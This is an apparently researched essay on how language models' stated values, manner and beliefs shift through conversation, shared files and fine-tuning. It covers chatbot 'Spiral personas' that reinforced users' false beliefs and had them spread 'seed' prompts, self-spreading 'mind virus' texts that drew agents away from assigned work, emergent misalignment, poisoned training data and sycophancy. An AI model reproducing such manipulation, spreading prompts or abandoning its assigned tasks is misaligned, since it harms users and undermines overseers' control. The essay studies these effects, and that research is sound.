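*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes another possibility, that the assistant is a loosely defined character and that, without a human partner, the model falls back on whatever manner its training reinforced most. That would fit the persona drift experiments, in which models pushed far from the assistant persona often became mystical and theatrical. Both this account and Alexander's predict that other models will have their own endpoints.

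### Where other models end up

Ko and Geiping tested this with debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate opened with a neutral statement and ran for 20 turns. One model had to support a claim and the other had to oppose it, and each received three reasons for its side. Some debates paired two copies of the same model and others paired different models. They converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly each model's way of talking. They called the last reply of a debate its endpoint.

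To check whether each model has a region of its own, called a basin, they calculated a separation score for each model A:

S(A) = min_B d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to their centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, and the minimum is its value for the nearest other model. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the nearest other model is farther away than the model's own spread.

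This test is much too easy to pass. The distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of both sets, so if D is the distance between their centres,

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

and the score can't fall below 1. Suppose two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1. Each has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between them are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is 2 although the models end up in exactly the same places. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2, and a high score might only mean that the nearest model's endpoints are widely scattered.

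Other evidence also supports the claim. Debates between copies started in a shared region and separated as they went on. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the models still separated when the researchers replaced the two sides with neutral discussants. It is reasonable to conclude that models have characteristic ways of talking that become more distinct over a conversation, though the score doesn't measure how distinct they are.

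When different models debated, each usually moved towards the other, but not equally. Ko and Geiping measured the pull on model A with

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

where s_A and s_B are the endpoints each model reaches with a copy of itself, and m_A is where A ends up when talking to B. If α is 0, the partner made no difference along the line between them, and if it is 1, A moved all the way to B's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. Claude also pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it.

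Some of that pull would appear even if the models had no influence on each other. If a model's debate with its copy ends somewhere unusual, its next debate will probably end closer to its normal position, and the formula counts part of that return as movement towards the partner. This makes a variable model look more easily influenced than a steady one. But a separate check, in which a judge model rated the debates for eight traits, found real influence. Other models commented on the conversation itself more often when they were talking to Claude Haiku, which often does this.

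Opinions behaved differently. After every turn, the researchers asked each model how far it supported the claim. Copies talking as neutral discussants settled at a level typical of their model, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku slightly opposed, and they didn't become steadily more extreme. In the debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, whichever side they took, while Grok held firm. So repetition doesn't amplify everything, and a partner's manner can spread without its opinions. This is more like two people picking up each other's turns of phrase over an evening than like a conversion.

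### Chatbots that announced an awakening

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began posting that their chatbot had "awakened". For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She called these chatbot characters "Spiral personas" after a symbol they often used. She found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to begin with GPT-4o, then a very widely used model. She thinks an update on 27 March is a more likely cause than the later one that became notorious for flattery.

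The accounts followed a rough sequence. A user reported that an entity had emerged, then introduced it on forums about AI consciousness, often with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. The user began posting about the persona instead of their earlier interests, and many users described themselves and the chatbot as a pair with a shared name or title. Some users then published, often at the chatbot's suggestion, "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chat, and "spores", longer texts that preserve one persona. People used these texts to move personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

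She found the pattern more often among people who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, people with mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. Psychosis was uncommon. Some of the relationships looked harmless to her, but she thinks most were parasitic because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs.

Public posts can show that something happens and what it looks like, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because people who tried a seed and lost interest are less likely to post about it. Lopez assumes ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, so even a thousand accounts would be about one in 190,000. The posts also can't establish causes or risk factors, because she had no comparison group. The cases resemble each other partly because she searched for similar ones. Most accounts lack full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether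 the user or the chatbot first brought up awakening.

Lopez argues that the main themes arose independently in most instances, because users were upset to find that others had posted "their" insights. This is some evidence of independence, but the users may have read the same forums, and they were all talking to the same model. In the comments, one critic compared her account to a description of Christianity that treats scripture as a text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe. The critic argued that if users think a conscious being needs their help, it is understandable and charitable for them to spread its messages. Lopez replied that kind motives don't make the relationship harmless, and that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

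*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, treats the text pattern as the thing that reproduces and the persona as only a symptom. Its most testable prediction is that the personas should split into distinct types by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. If they are still as uniform as they were in 2025, the comparison with parasites has little predictive value.

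A laboratory version avoids many of these problems. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built texts designed to spread an idea from one AI agent to another. A language model repeatedly rewrote the candidate texts, and the researchers kept those that spread best. In one experiment, an agent carrying such a text exchanged messages with a fresh agent, and the software then erased the conversation, leaving only the files the fresh agent had saved. If those files contained the idea and directions for spreading it, that agent went on to meet the next one. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability p, the idea can spread through a network when infected agents each meet more than 1/p others, which is more than ten when p is 10%.

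Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many lost their content as they spread. One text began as a request for agents to write down a stance on the rights of AI systems, but after several meetings only a ritual of recognising the next mind remained. The texts that kept their message best included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

Many of the successful texts also shared a style, whatever idea they carried. They were full of talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance, mirrors and echoes, resembling the bliss transcripts and the Spiral manifestos. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models associate these themes with the spread of ideologies. The model rewriting the texts knew it was designing a belief to spread, so it may also have been writing what it thought such beliefs sound like.

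The results support Lopez's claim that a text can call up a similar character elsewhere. They don't show that such a text would spread unaided, because the researchers had selected the texts for their ability to spread. The more capable models were mostly less susceptible, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

### The agents' religion

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that prompts a language model every few hours and gives it a file describing its personality. Within days, agents were posting sermons and testimonials for "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans and moulting. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the forum, found clusters of posts in religious language and left open whether similar prompts, coordination between agents or both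 had produced them.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this people had prompted. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who steps in will make the intervals less regular. The paper measures this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 0.5, 12, 1 and 2.5 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.17.

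Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classes 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The founding post of Crustafarianism came from an account in the irregular group and advertised 63 vacant seats for prophets. A security breach then took the forum offline, and people had to reconnect their agents. Crustafarian material fell from 0.51% of content before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards. Li concludes that the religion depended on people to keep it going.

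The percentages are rough because Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and it excluded the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times. It probably also misses many autonomous agents. An agent that checks the forum every four hours but posts at random on one visit in five would score about √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89, which puts it in the undecided middle group. An agent that posted punctually before and after the shutdown could even count as irregular, unless the calculation skips the shutdown. But a regular schedule doesn't rule out human influence, because an owner can write the religion into the agent's personality file. Religious posts might also have declined because people tired of the joke.

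Evidence other than timing also points to human involvement. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that a flaw let people post directly as any agent. People probably also keep such forums lively. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of people who run Moltbook agents, credits them with sustaining the agents' novelty while the agents' posts become more alike.

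### What resembles conversion

| | Spiritual bliss | Spiral personas | Crustafarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within 30 turns in most conversations | One prompt for some models; weeks for users | Days after the forum opened |
| Breadth | Subject, tone and form of replies; other values unmeasured | The chatbot's account of itself; the user's interests and online life | Posts; conduct elsewhere unmeasured |
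| New identity talk | Two copies write as one consciousness | Names, titles and declarations of awakening | Prophets and congregations |
| Social reinforcement | Each copy echoes the other | The user, other users and other personas | Weak, as agents rarely answered each other |
| Durability | Ends with the conversation | Months, with help from the user, saved texts and memory | Fell by almost two-thirds after the shutdown |
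| Human part | Sets up the conversation and keeps it running | Supplies encouragement, memory and transport | Probably founded it and kept it going |

All three cases most resemble conversion in how the models talk about their identity, which is also the weakest evidence. Snow and Machalek looked for signs of conversion in how people talk, but a language model can write like a convert whenever its context calls for it. Lofland and Stark's distinction between verbal and total converts is more useful here because it also considers whether conduct changes.

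The best evidence of changed conduct comes from laboratory experiments. In another experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them carried a text about saving whales. Several of the others, all copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, left their assigned work, wrote code for interpreting whale calls and recorded the new mission in their notes. Gemini 3 Flash agents that met a text about AI supremacy sometimes wrote scripts to spread it and planned to exclude agents that hadn't joined. Obedience may explain part of the whale result, because the agent carrying the text had handed out tasks and models are trained to take on tasks. Idle agents with no prior task or identity were the easiest to recruit, which resembles Lofland and Stark's finding that people who joined the group they studied had weak ties outside it.

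Crustafarianism resembles human conversion the least. Research on conversion in people emphasizes bonds with members and intensive contact most, and Moltbook offered hardly any of either. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks. About nine in ten posts on the forum's viral themes, including the religion, started a new thread instead of replying to someone.

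The Spiral cases come closest to conversion, but the user may be the one who converted. Users lost their old interests, took new titles and spent hours a day with a chatbot that was always available, while the chatbot's weights never changed. Lopez saw users recover when the chatbot told them too blatant a lie. The phenomenon declined after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, although the company soon brought the model back and some users carried on.

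Users also affect how far a chatbot goes. In the invented example, a user with a spreadsheet kept k at 0.2, and the spiritual share stayed near 6%. A user who answers every mystical remark with another brings k close to 1, as a second copy of Claude would. A user who also introduces mysticism of their own can raise the share faster than two copies could.

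## How long a change lasts, and what resets it

A change in a model's stated values has to be stored somewhere to last, which can be the current conversation, a summary of that conversation, a note that software loads into later chats, or the weights. How long the change lasts depends mostly on where it is stored. Some of the chatbot personas that users believed had awakened lasted for months because something carried them from one chat to the next, such as a saved text that the user pasted in again.

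### The persistence ratio of a model

Coppock's persistence ratio compares people who read an argument with people who didn't. With a model, its own baseline can replace the comparison group:

γ = (y_later − y_base) / (y_after − y_base)

Suppose a model supports a policy in 40% of new chats and in 70% of chats that contain an argument for it. The experimenter then asks again in new chats without the argument, and the model supports the policy in 42% of them. The share of the change that remains is (42 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 2/30, or about 0.07. Coppock's average for people was 0.44 after ten days, and newspaper op-eds kept half their effect for a month, so the model seems to have lost far more of the change, and to have lost it immediately.

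That comparison is less informative than it seems. If nothing carries over, the fresh session has the same weights and context as the baseline, so the true ratio is zero and the extra 2 points are due to chance. With 100 chats per condition, the difference between the two sessions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the measured ratio could fall anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5, a range that includes the human average. If thousands of chats still gave a ratio of 0.5, the experimenter should suspect a leak, such as a memory feature left on by mistake.

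Elapsed time has no effect either. If the user reopens the old chat a year later, the software sends the model the same text, and as long as the operator still runs the same weights, the answer is again "support" 70% of the time. The ratio after a year is 1, which few experiments on people could match. A model loses a change of mind when the text in its context changes, rather than over weeks as people do, so it is more useful to ask what has to be added to that text or removed from it.

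### Fifty-seven coding sessions

A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs for a user, and it can work for hours in one conversation. *ContextEcho* tests how such a conversation affects the assistant's manner. Twenty-nine volunteers donated 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The longest contained 2,484 user messages.

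A question asked in the middle of a session would become part of it and affect whatever came next. The researchers therefore copied the session at a chosen point, told the model in the copy to set the coding aside, asked one question and discarded the copy. Their main measure uses five questions, such as which programming language the model likes best and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (the usual assistant manner has gone) to 3 (fully intact) without knowing what had preceded the question. For the control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift is the difference:

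Δ = score after filler − score after the real session

In one pair of answers, the model said after the filler that it had no preferences, and after the session it chose Python.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, and tested nearly all of the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift |
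|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Neither Llama 3.3 nor Opus 4.1 drifted, but for different reasons. Llama kept a strong assistant manner. Opus 4.1 had little of that manner to lose, since it talked freely about its preferences even after the filler.

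Where drift occurred, it came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 after one step of the agent's work, Haiku 4.5 by 0.64 after five steps, and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.68 after 25. None had drifted much further after 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, which the researchers ran mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, drift was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. A shuffled session, or a session from someone else's project, had about the same effect as the real one. A model in these sessions therefore seems to pick up the tone of the kind of text it is given.

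The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Sonnet 5's average drift was 0.17, but it fell as low as −0.12 when models from other companies did the scoring, so Sonnet 5 may not have drifted at all. The judges agreed on which models drifted more. Response length, which can be measured without a judge, also showed an effect. When asked for a single command and nothing else, three of the four Claude models on the main session typically wrote about seven times as much after the session as after the filler. Newer models vary as widely as older ones. In a test from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

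These results concern the models' manner. No question in the set asks about a moral or political issue, and naming a favourite programming language doesn't show that a model has changed its mind about whether the nurse should lie. Manner may also have more than one part. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models near the assistant end of their axis, but these coding sessions moved models away from the assistant's usual tone. *ContextEcho* pushed a drifted Qwen model back along that axis, and its answers didn't regain the assistant manner.

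### Whether a change fades when the subject does

An argument's effect might fade as unrelated conversation follows it. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. A model's character depends heavily on the latest message, which suggests the effect would fade. But models also tend to stick to earlier answers they can see, and a concession stays visible for the rest of the chat.

*ContextEcho* does track one influence over later turns, though it is an instruction rather than an argument. The researchers inserted a short exchange into the drifted sessions, telling the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and then showing it how to answer with a one-line command. Scores rose to near 3 on nearly all the models. Across ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average was 1.54 without the exchange and 2.91 with it.

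Part of that rise doesn't depend on the reminder's content. Exchanges with the same structure about unit conversions, headings or numbered lists raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, achieving a quarter to nearly half of the improvement. Any short, orderly interruption seems to help. The rest of the improvement is partly circular, because the reminder instructs the model to deny having preferences and the test then asks about its preferences. The reminder also raised the score of Opus 4.1, which hadn't drifted, from 0.93 to 2.77, three times its score after filler, so it seems to impose a way of answering more than it restores one.

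The reminder's effect on manner was still close to the maximum about 100 messages later, but its effect on formatting had mostly faded. In a separate test, Sonnet 5 had to produce data in a strict format. The reminder raised its success rate by 12.9 points when the test came immediately and by 3.3 points after 100 messages of further work, a persistence ratio of about 0.26. The unit-conversion exchange helped just as much at first but had no effect after 100 messages.

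The same procedure would work for a changed position. An experimenter could argue with a model until it says the nurse should lie, then continue the conversation with spreadsheet work. After 10, 50 and 200 turns, the experimenter would copy the conversation and ask for the verdict in the copy. The control would be the same spreadsheet work without the argument, because the work itself may shift the verdict. If the ratio stayed near 1 after 200 turns, the model would be holding on to its new position better than most people do. Some fading seems likely given the formatting result, but a verdict that the model has defended in its own words may not fade the way an instruction about formats does.

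### Summaries

*ContextEcho* found no reliable reset of manner after compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, drift changed by an average of −0.03 from just before to just after. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as no change, a wide margin given that drift in those sessions averaged only 0.17. The confidence interval runs from −0.07 to +0.02, which rules out a full reset but allows for compaction removing over 40% of the drift. In the four Claude models on the main session, where drift was mostly larger, it rose after compaction about as often as it fell.

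This result probably doesn't carry over to positions. If any coding session produces the same manner, a summary of coding work followed by more coding will produce it too. But a position depends on particular arguments and concessions, which a summary can leave out. If the conversation about the nurse is summarized only as a request for ethical advice, the model's verdict should return to its usual 80 to 20.

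The summary might instead record that the user and the assistant agreed that the nurse should lie. It would then present the conclusion as the model's own and leave out the arguments for it, including the weak ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma became more confident in an answer just from seeing it attributed to itself, so such a summary might make the position harder to change than the full conversation did. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by writing both kinds of summary and asking the model for its verdict after each.

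### Notes and files

The notes that many products keep about a user, and the files an agent reads at the start of each session, remain after the chat ends. A changed position recorded there lasts until someone deletes it, the model rewrites it, or the software stops loading it.

Geng writes in AIhub that memory mechanisms amplify belief drift. That is plausible, but the article reports no test of it. In the team's experiments, the debate or reading material itself was in the context. A note saved to memory is much shorter than a debate and might have much less effect.

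The clearest evidence that files can carry an idea comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose agents passed on some ideas through saved files alone but lost the content of many others. A note therefore doesn't fade with time, but it can degrade with copying. The researchers selected the texts for their ability to spread, so an ordinary change of position would probably survive fewer rewritings. A fair test would have one group of models argue about the nurse and another group discuss something else, let the product write its own notes, and then ask both groups for a verdict in new chats.

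### Changes to the weights

A change in the weights affects every chat, including chats with people who had no part in causing it. Developers make such changes deliberately through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change much more of the model's behavior than the examples cover.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20%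 of the time, and the original model never did. Of the changes described so far, this comes closest to a lasting conversion, because the model's stated views on many subjects change together and stay changed in every new chat.

Emergent misalignment is also surprisingly easy to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a version of GPT-4o that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 2% as many examples as in the original training, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well and left 0.5% misaligned. But some other kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The habit of writing insecure code also persisted more than the broad misalignment it had caused,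 as the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) brought misaligned models back to nearly normal behaviour without retraining them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they adjusted single features inside the network that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or deceptiveness.

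Further training can leave some misalignment that doesn't show up on the standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Its misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when the prompt also asked for answers in the form of code, as in the original training, 0.41% were misaligned. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, but a model without the fine-tuning gave none.

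The residue was much larger when the good and bad examples were mixed in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the code format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So a persistence ratio for a trained-in change depends on which questions are asked, and someone who asked only the standard ones would conclude that the change was gone.

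Retiring the model may not end the change either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

### How well a trained-in belief stands up to argument

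A change that reaches every new chat could still collapse as soon as someone questions it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each fact in two ways, first through a persuasive instruction in the context, the best of 20 candidates, and separately through fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true.

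Both methods got the model to use the fact. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, a model would apply that temperature when writing software for an oven. To challenge the fact, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their context often gave it up, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

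The most absurd facts were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. New training seems to hold best when it contradicts little of what the model learned earlier.

Four turns is a short debate. Tang and colleagues' stubborn user often talked current models out of true facts in five turns, so a belief as firm as a model's ordinary knowledge may not be very firm. Slocum and colleagues also tested only facts, and they say their results may not cover moral beliefs. The experiments on emergent misalignment involve something like values, but they reversed the change by training or by adjusting the network, and didn't try argument. A useful experiment would test whether a user could talk a misaligned model out of the view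 that AI should enslave humans, and whether the view would be back in the next chat. It presumably would, since the weights would not have changed.

Training can also affect how deeply a model takes in information from its context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document starting with a statement of its fact. They then put a new false fact at the start of the model's prompt. On simple questions, the fine-tuned model treated such a fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. The original model often went along with the fact, but it almost always said that the prompt had supplied it. When a user pushed back, the fine-tuned model held on to the new fact better than the original did, but not as well as models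 that had learned the fact through training.

That suggests one reason changes in the context are shallow. The source of the idea is still in the context, so the model can treat the idea as something it was told. A belief in the weights has no visible source for the model to discount, so it is more like the opinion of a voter who has forgotten the advertisement behind it.

### When "less durable" is true

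| Where the change is | What ends it | Compared with a change of mind in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | A new chat, or later text that outweighs it | Unaffected by time, but probably weakened by further talk |
| Summary | A summary that leaves it out | Depends on the wording of the summary |
| Notes and files | Deletion, rewriting, or software that stops loading them | No forgetting, but errors accumulate with rewriting |
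| Weights | More training, or a replacement model | Firmer under challenge than a change in the context, but a few hundred examples can undo some changes |

In the most common case, where a user argues with a chatbot and then closes the window, changes last less long in models than in people. However deeply the argument affected the model, the change is lost because the chatbot has no memory. A person who changes their mind also takes the new opinion into every later conversation, while the chatbot's other users, talking to the same weights at the same moment, never see it.

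When fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the model carries its new character into every chat, and users can't undo this by starting a new one. Such changes can be easy to reverse, but only for someone who has access to the training process and knows that something needs reversing. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed training shows how easily that person could be misled.

Summaries and notes fall between these cases, and the evidence on them mostly concerns manner, or ideas that researchers chose for their ability to spread. I expect the claim to become less true as products carry more from one chat to the next, because it depends on a reset that developers designed and are already undoing.

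## Whether the susceptibility comes from human text or from later training

The ease with which models change their stated values may result from a design choice, as the reset at the end of a chat does. Developers train models to write replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. The susceptibility may instead come from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text where people argue, concede and flatter each other. If training that rewards agreement explains most of the susceptibility, its resemblance to human persuasion is superficial and developers could remove it.

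| Explanation | In a base model | What should move an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitates how people in its training text respond | Already easy to move | Cues that move people, such as expertise, with differences between characters |
| Post-training rewards agreement | Hard to move | The user's opinion, with or without reasons |
| The model treats its context as evidence about what comes next | Already easy to move | Any text that makes a different answer more likely, whoever wrote it |

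All three explanations could be partly true. Imitation and context as evidence are compatible, because the first concerns what a model has learned about people and the second concerns how it uses the text it is given.

### Characters from the training text

If the persona selection model is right that the assistant is one of the characters a base model learned to write, the assistant should bring human habits with it, including giving in. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that flattery is one of these habits. Researchers found features inside a network that respond strongly to passages of pre-training text in which people are sycophantic, and strengthening those features made the assistant sycophantic too. This shows that the network could already flatter, but not how often it would have done so without post-training.

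Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant in base models by taking the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and pushing the base versions along it. Base models don't take turns in a conversation, so they gave them unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each setting. Near the assistant end, the base models more often described supportive work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. They also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

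A character made from therapists and consultants would probably accommodate the person it is talking to. But Llama's self-descriptions also became less curious and open-minded, which doesn't fit a character that is easily persuaded. Lu and colleagues didn't measure persuasion in this experiment. They also found the axis using finished models, so the experiment can't show that a base model would default to this character without later training.

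The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that developers described the assistant in very little detail and left the models to fill in the rest. Nobody wrote down how firmly the assistant should hold its view on whether the nurse may lie, so the model has to get that from elsewhere, and one source is what people have written about earlier chatbots.

In the discussion under *the void*, one commenter objects that post-training applies far more pressure than pre-training and overrides the influence of the pre-training text. Another replies that many characters would behave acceptably during post-training, so the pre-training text can still determine which one the model adopts. This reply is persuasive for susceptibility, because a character who holds firm and one who gives way may behave the same until someone argues with them.

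Some behaviour doesn't look like imitation. Researchers can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, though no person would be persuaded by them. Marks and colleagues treat this as a fault in the network that disrupts its portrayal of the character, much as getting an author drunk would spoil a novel. That may be right, but if every inhuman response is treated as a failure to portray the character, very little could count against the theory.

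### Context as evidence

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chat model to a performer in improvised theatre. The model doesn't commit to one character at the start. It keeps a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range. This is close to Bayesian inference, in which each new piece of evidence changes how likely the competing hypotheses are:

P(y | x, c) = Σ P(y | x, h) · P(h | c)

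As before, x is the question, y is the answer and c is the context. Each h is a hypothesis about what kind of speaker is answering. The model's answer is an average over these speakers, weighted by how well each fits the context.

Suppose the model assigns probability to only two possible assistants in the nurse's dilemma. One puts honesty first and answers "truth" 95% of the time, and the other puts kindness first and answers "truth" 5% of the time. If the honest assistant starts out five times as likely as the kind one, the model answers "truth" 80% of the time in a new chat. The user then argues, and the model's replies include some concessions. If the kind assistant is three times as likely as the honest one to make each concession, the odds of honest to kind go from 5:1 to 5:3, then 5:9, then 5:27. After three concessions, the model answers "lie" 81% of the time.

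This would happen even if all the arguments were bad. When the user opens a new chat, the three concessions are gone, so the odds return to 5:1 and "truth" to 80%. The explanation therefore predicts both the large shifts and their complete disappearance once the text is gone. The example exaggerates the speed of the shift because it treats each concession as independent evidence, although someone who has conceded once is likely to concede again.

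Two earlier findings fit this account particularly well. In experiments where nobody asked for agreement, models moved towards the politics of texts they had only summarised, and GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted towards an essay's view of him even when the user had supplied the essay.

Gemma tended to switch when an adviser no better than chance disagreed, which seems to count against the idea that the susceptibility comes from human text. But a language model learns to predict text, and people in that text may well back down when they meet an objection, whatever its merits. To test this, researchers would have to count how often people in the training data back down when someone objects.

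Marks and colleagues describe a stronger version of the idea, in which fine-tuning is also evidence about which character the model should play. Each training example makes the characters who would have written it more likely, and the change lasts because it is in the weights. They think this version is somewhat too strong, but it explains why the same narrow training can have different effects. Training a model on insecure code makes it broadly malicious, but training it on the same code does not if the user's message asks for insecure code, because a character who writes it on request need not be malicious.

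### Rewarding agreement

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. People compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to score replies as those people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its replies score higher.

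Suppose a user writes that the nurse was right to lie and asks whether the assistant agrees. Reply A praises the user's compassion and agrees. Reply B respects the compassion but argues that a man who asks a direct question deserves a true answer. If raters choose A in 60% of comparisons like this, the formula that preference models commonly use is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The gap between them comes out as ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard mathematical treatment, the later training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41β), which is 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes. An assistant that used to write A half the time would write it 60% of the time if β is 1, and 88% if β is 5. A mild preference among the raters has become a strong habit in the model.

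*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that RLHF increases sycophancy only if agreeing replies are more common among the highest-scoring replies than among all the replies the model would write before this training. The paper also proposes a correction that keeps the model as close as possible to the usual result of RLHF without letting sycophancy rise above its earlier level. This would remove the sycophancy that preference training adds but leave any that was already there.

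People who blame RLHF for sycophancy usually cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. But in their results, Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and the training increased only some forms of sycophancy. On one measure the rate rose from about 20% to 30%, according to the discussion under "the void". When the researchers instead had the model write several replies and kept the one that the same preference model scored highest, some forms of sycophancy fell substantially.

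The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of post-training making a model more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. It attributed the problem to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery increased between versions of the same product, so pre-training is unlikely to have caused the increase. But we can learn little from this case about how sycophantic GPT-4o was before the update, or why. The case also concerns flattery, and a model that praises a user's bad poem may not be any easier to argue out of a moral position.

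### Measuring models at each stage

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence against the RLHF explanation in 2022, before Sharma and colleagues' paper. They gave models short biographies of users with stated opinions and asked for the model's own view. Models agreed with the user about equally often whether they had gone through many steps of RLHF or none. The researchers suggested that pre-training text contains many conversations between people with similar views, for instance on Reddit. If so, the model is predicting that whoever answers an opinionated person on a forum probably shares the opinion, rather than imitating someone who gives in or changes their mind.

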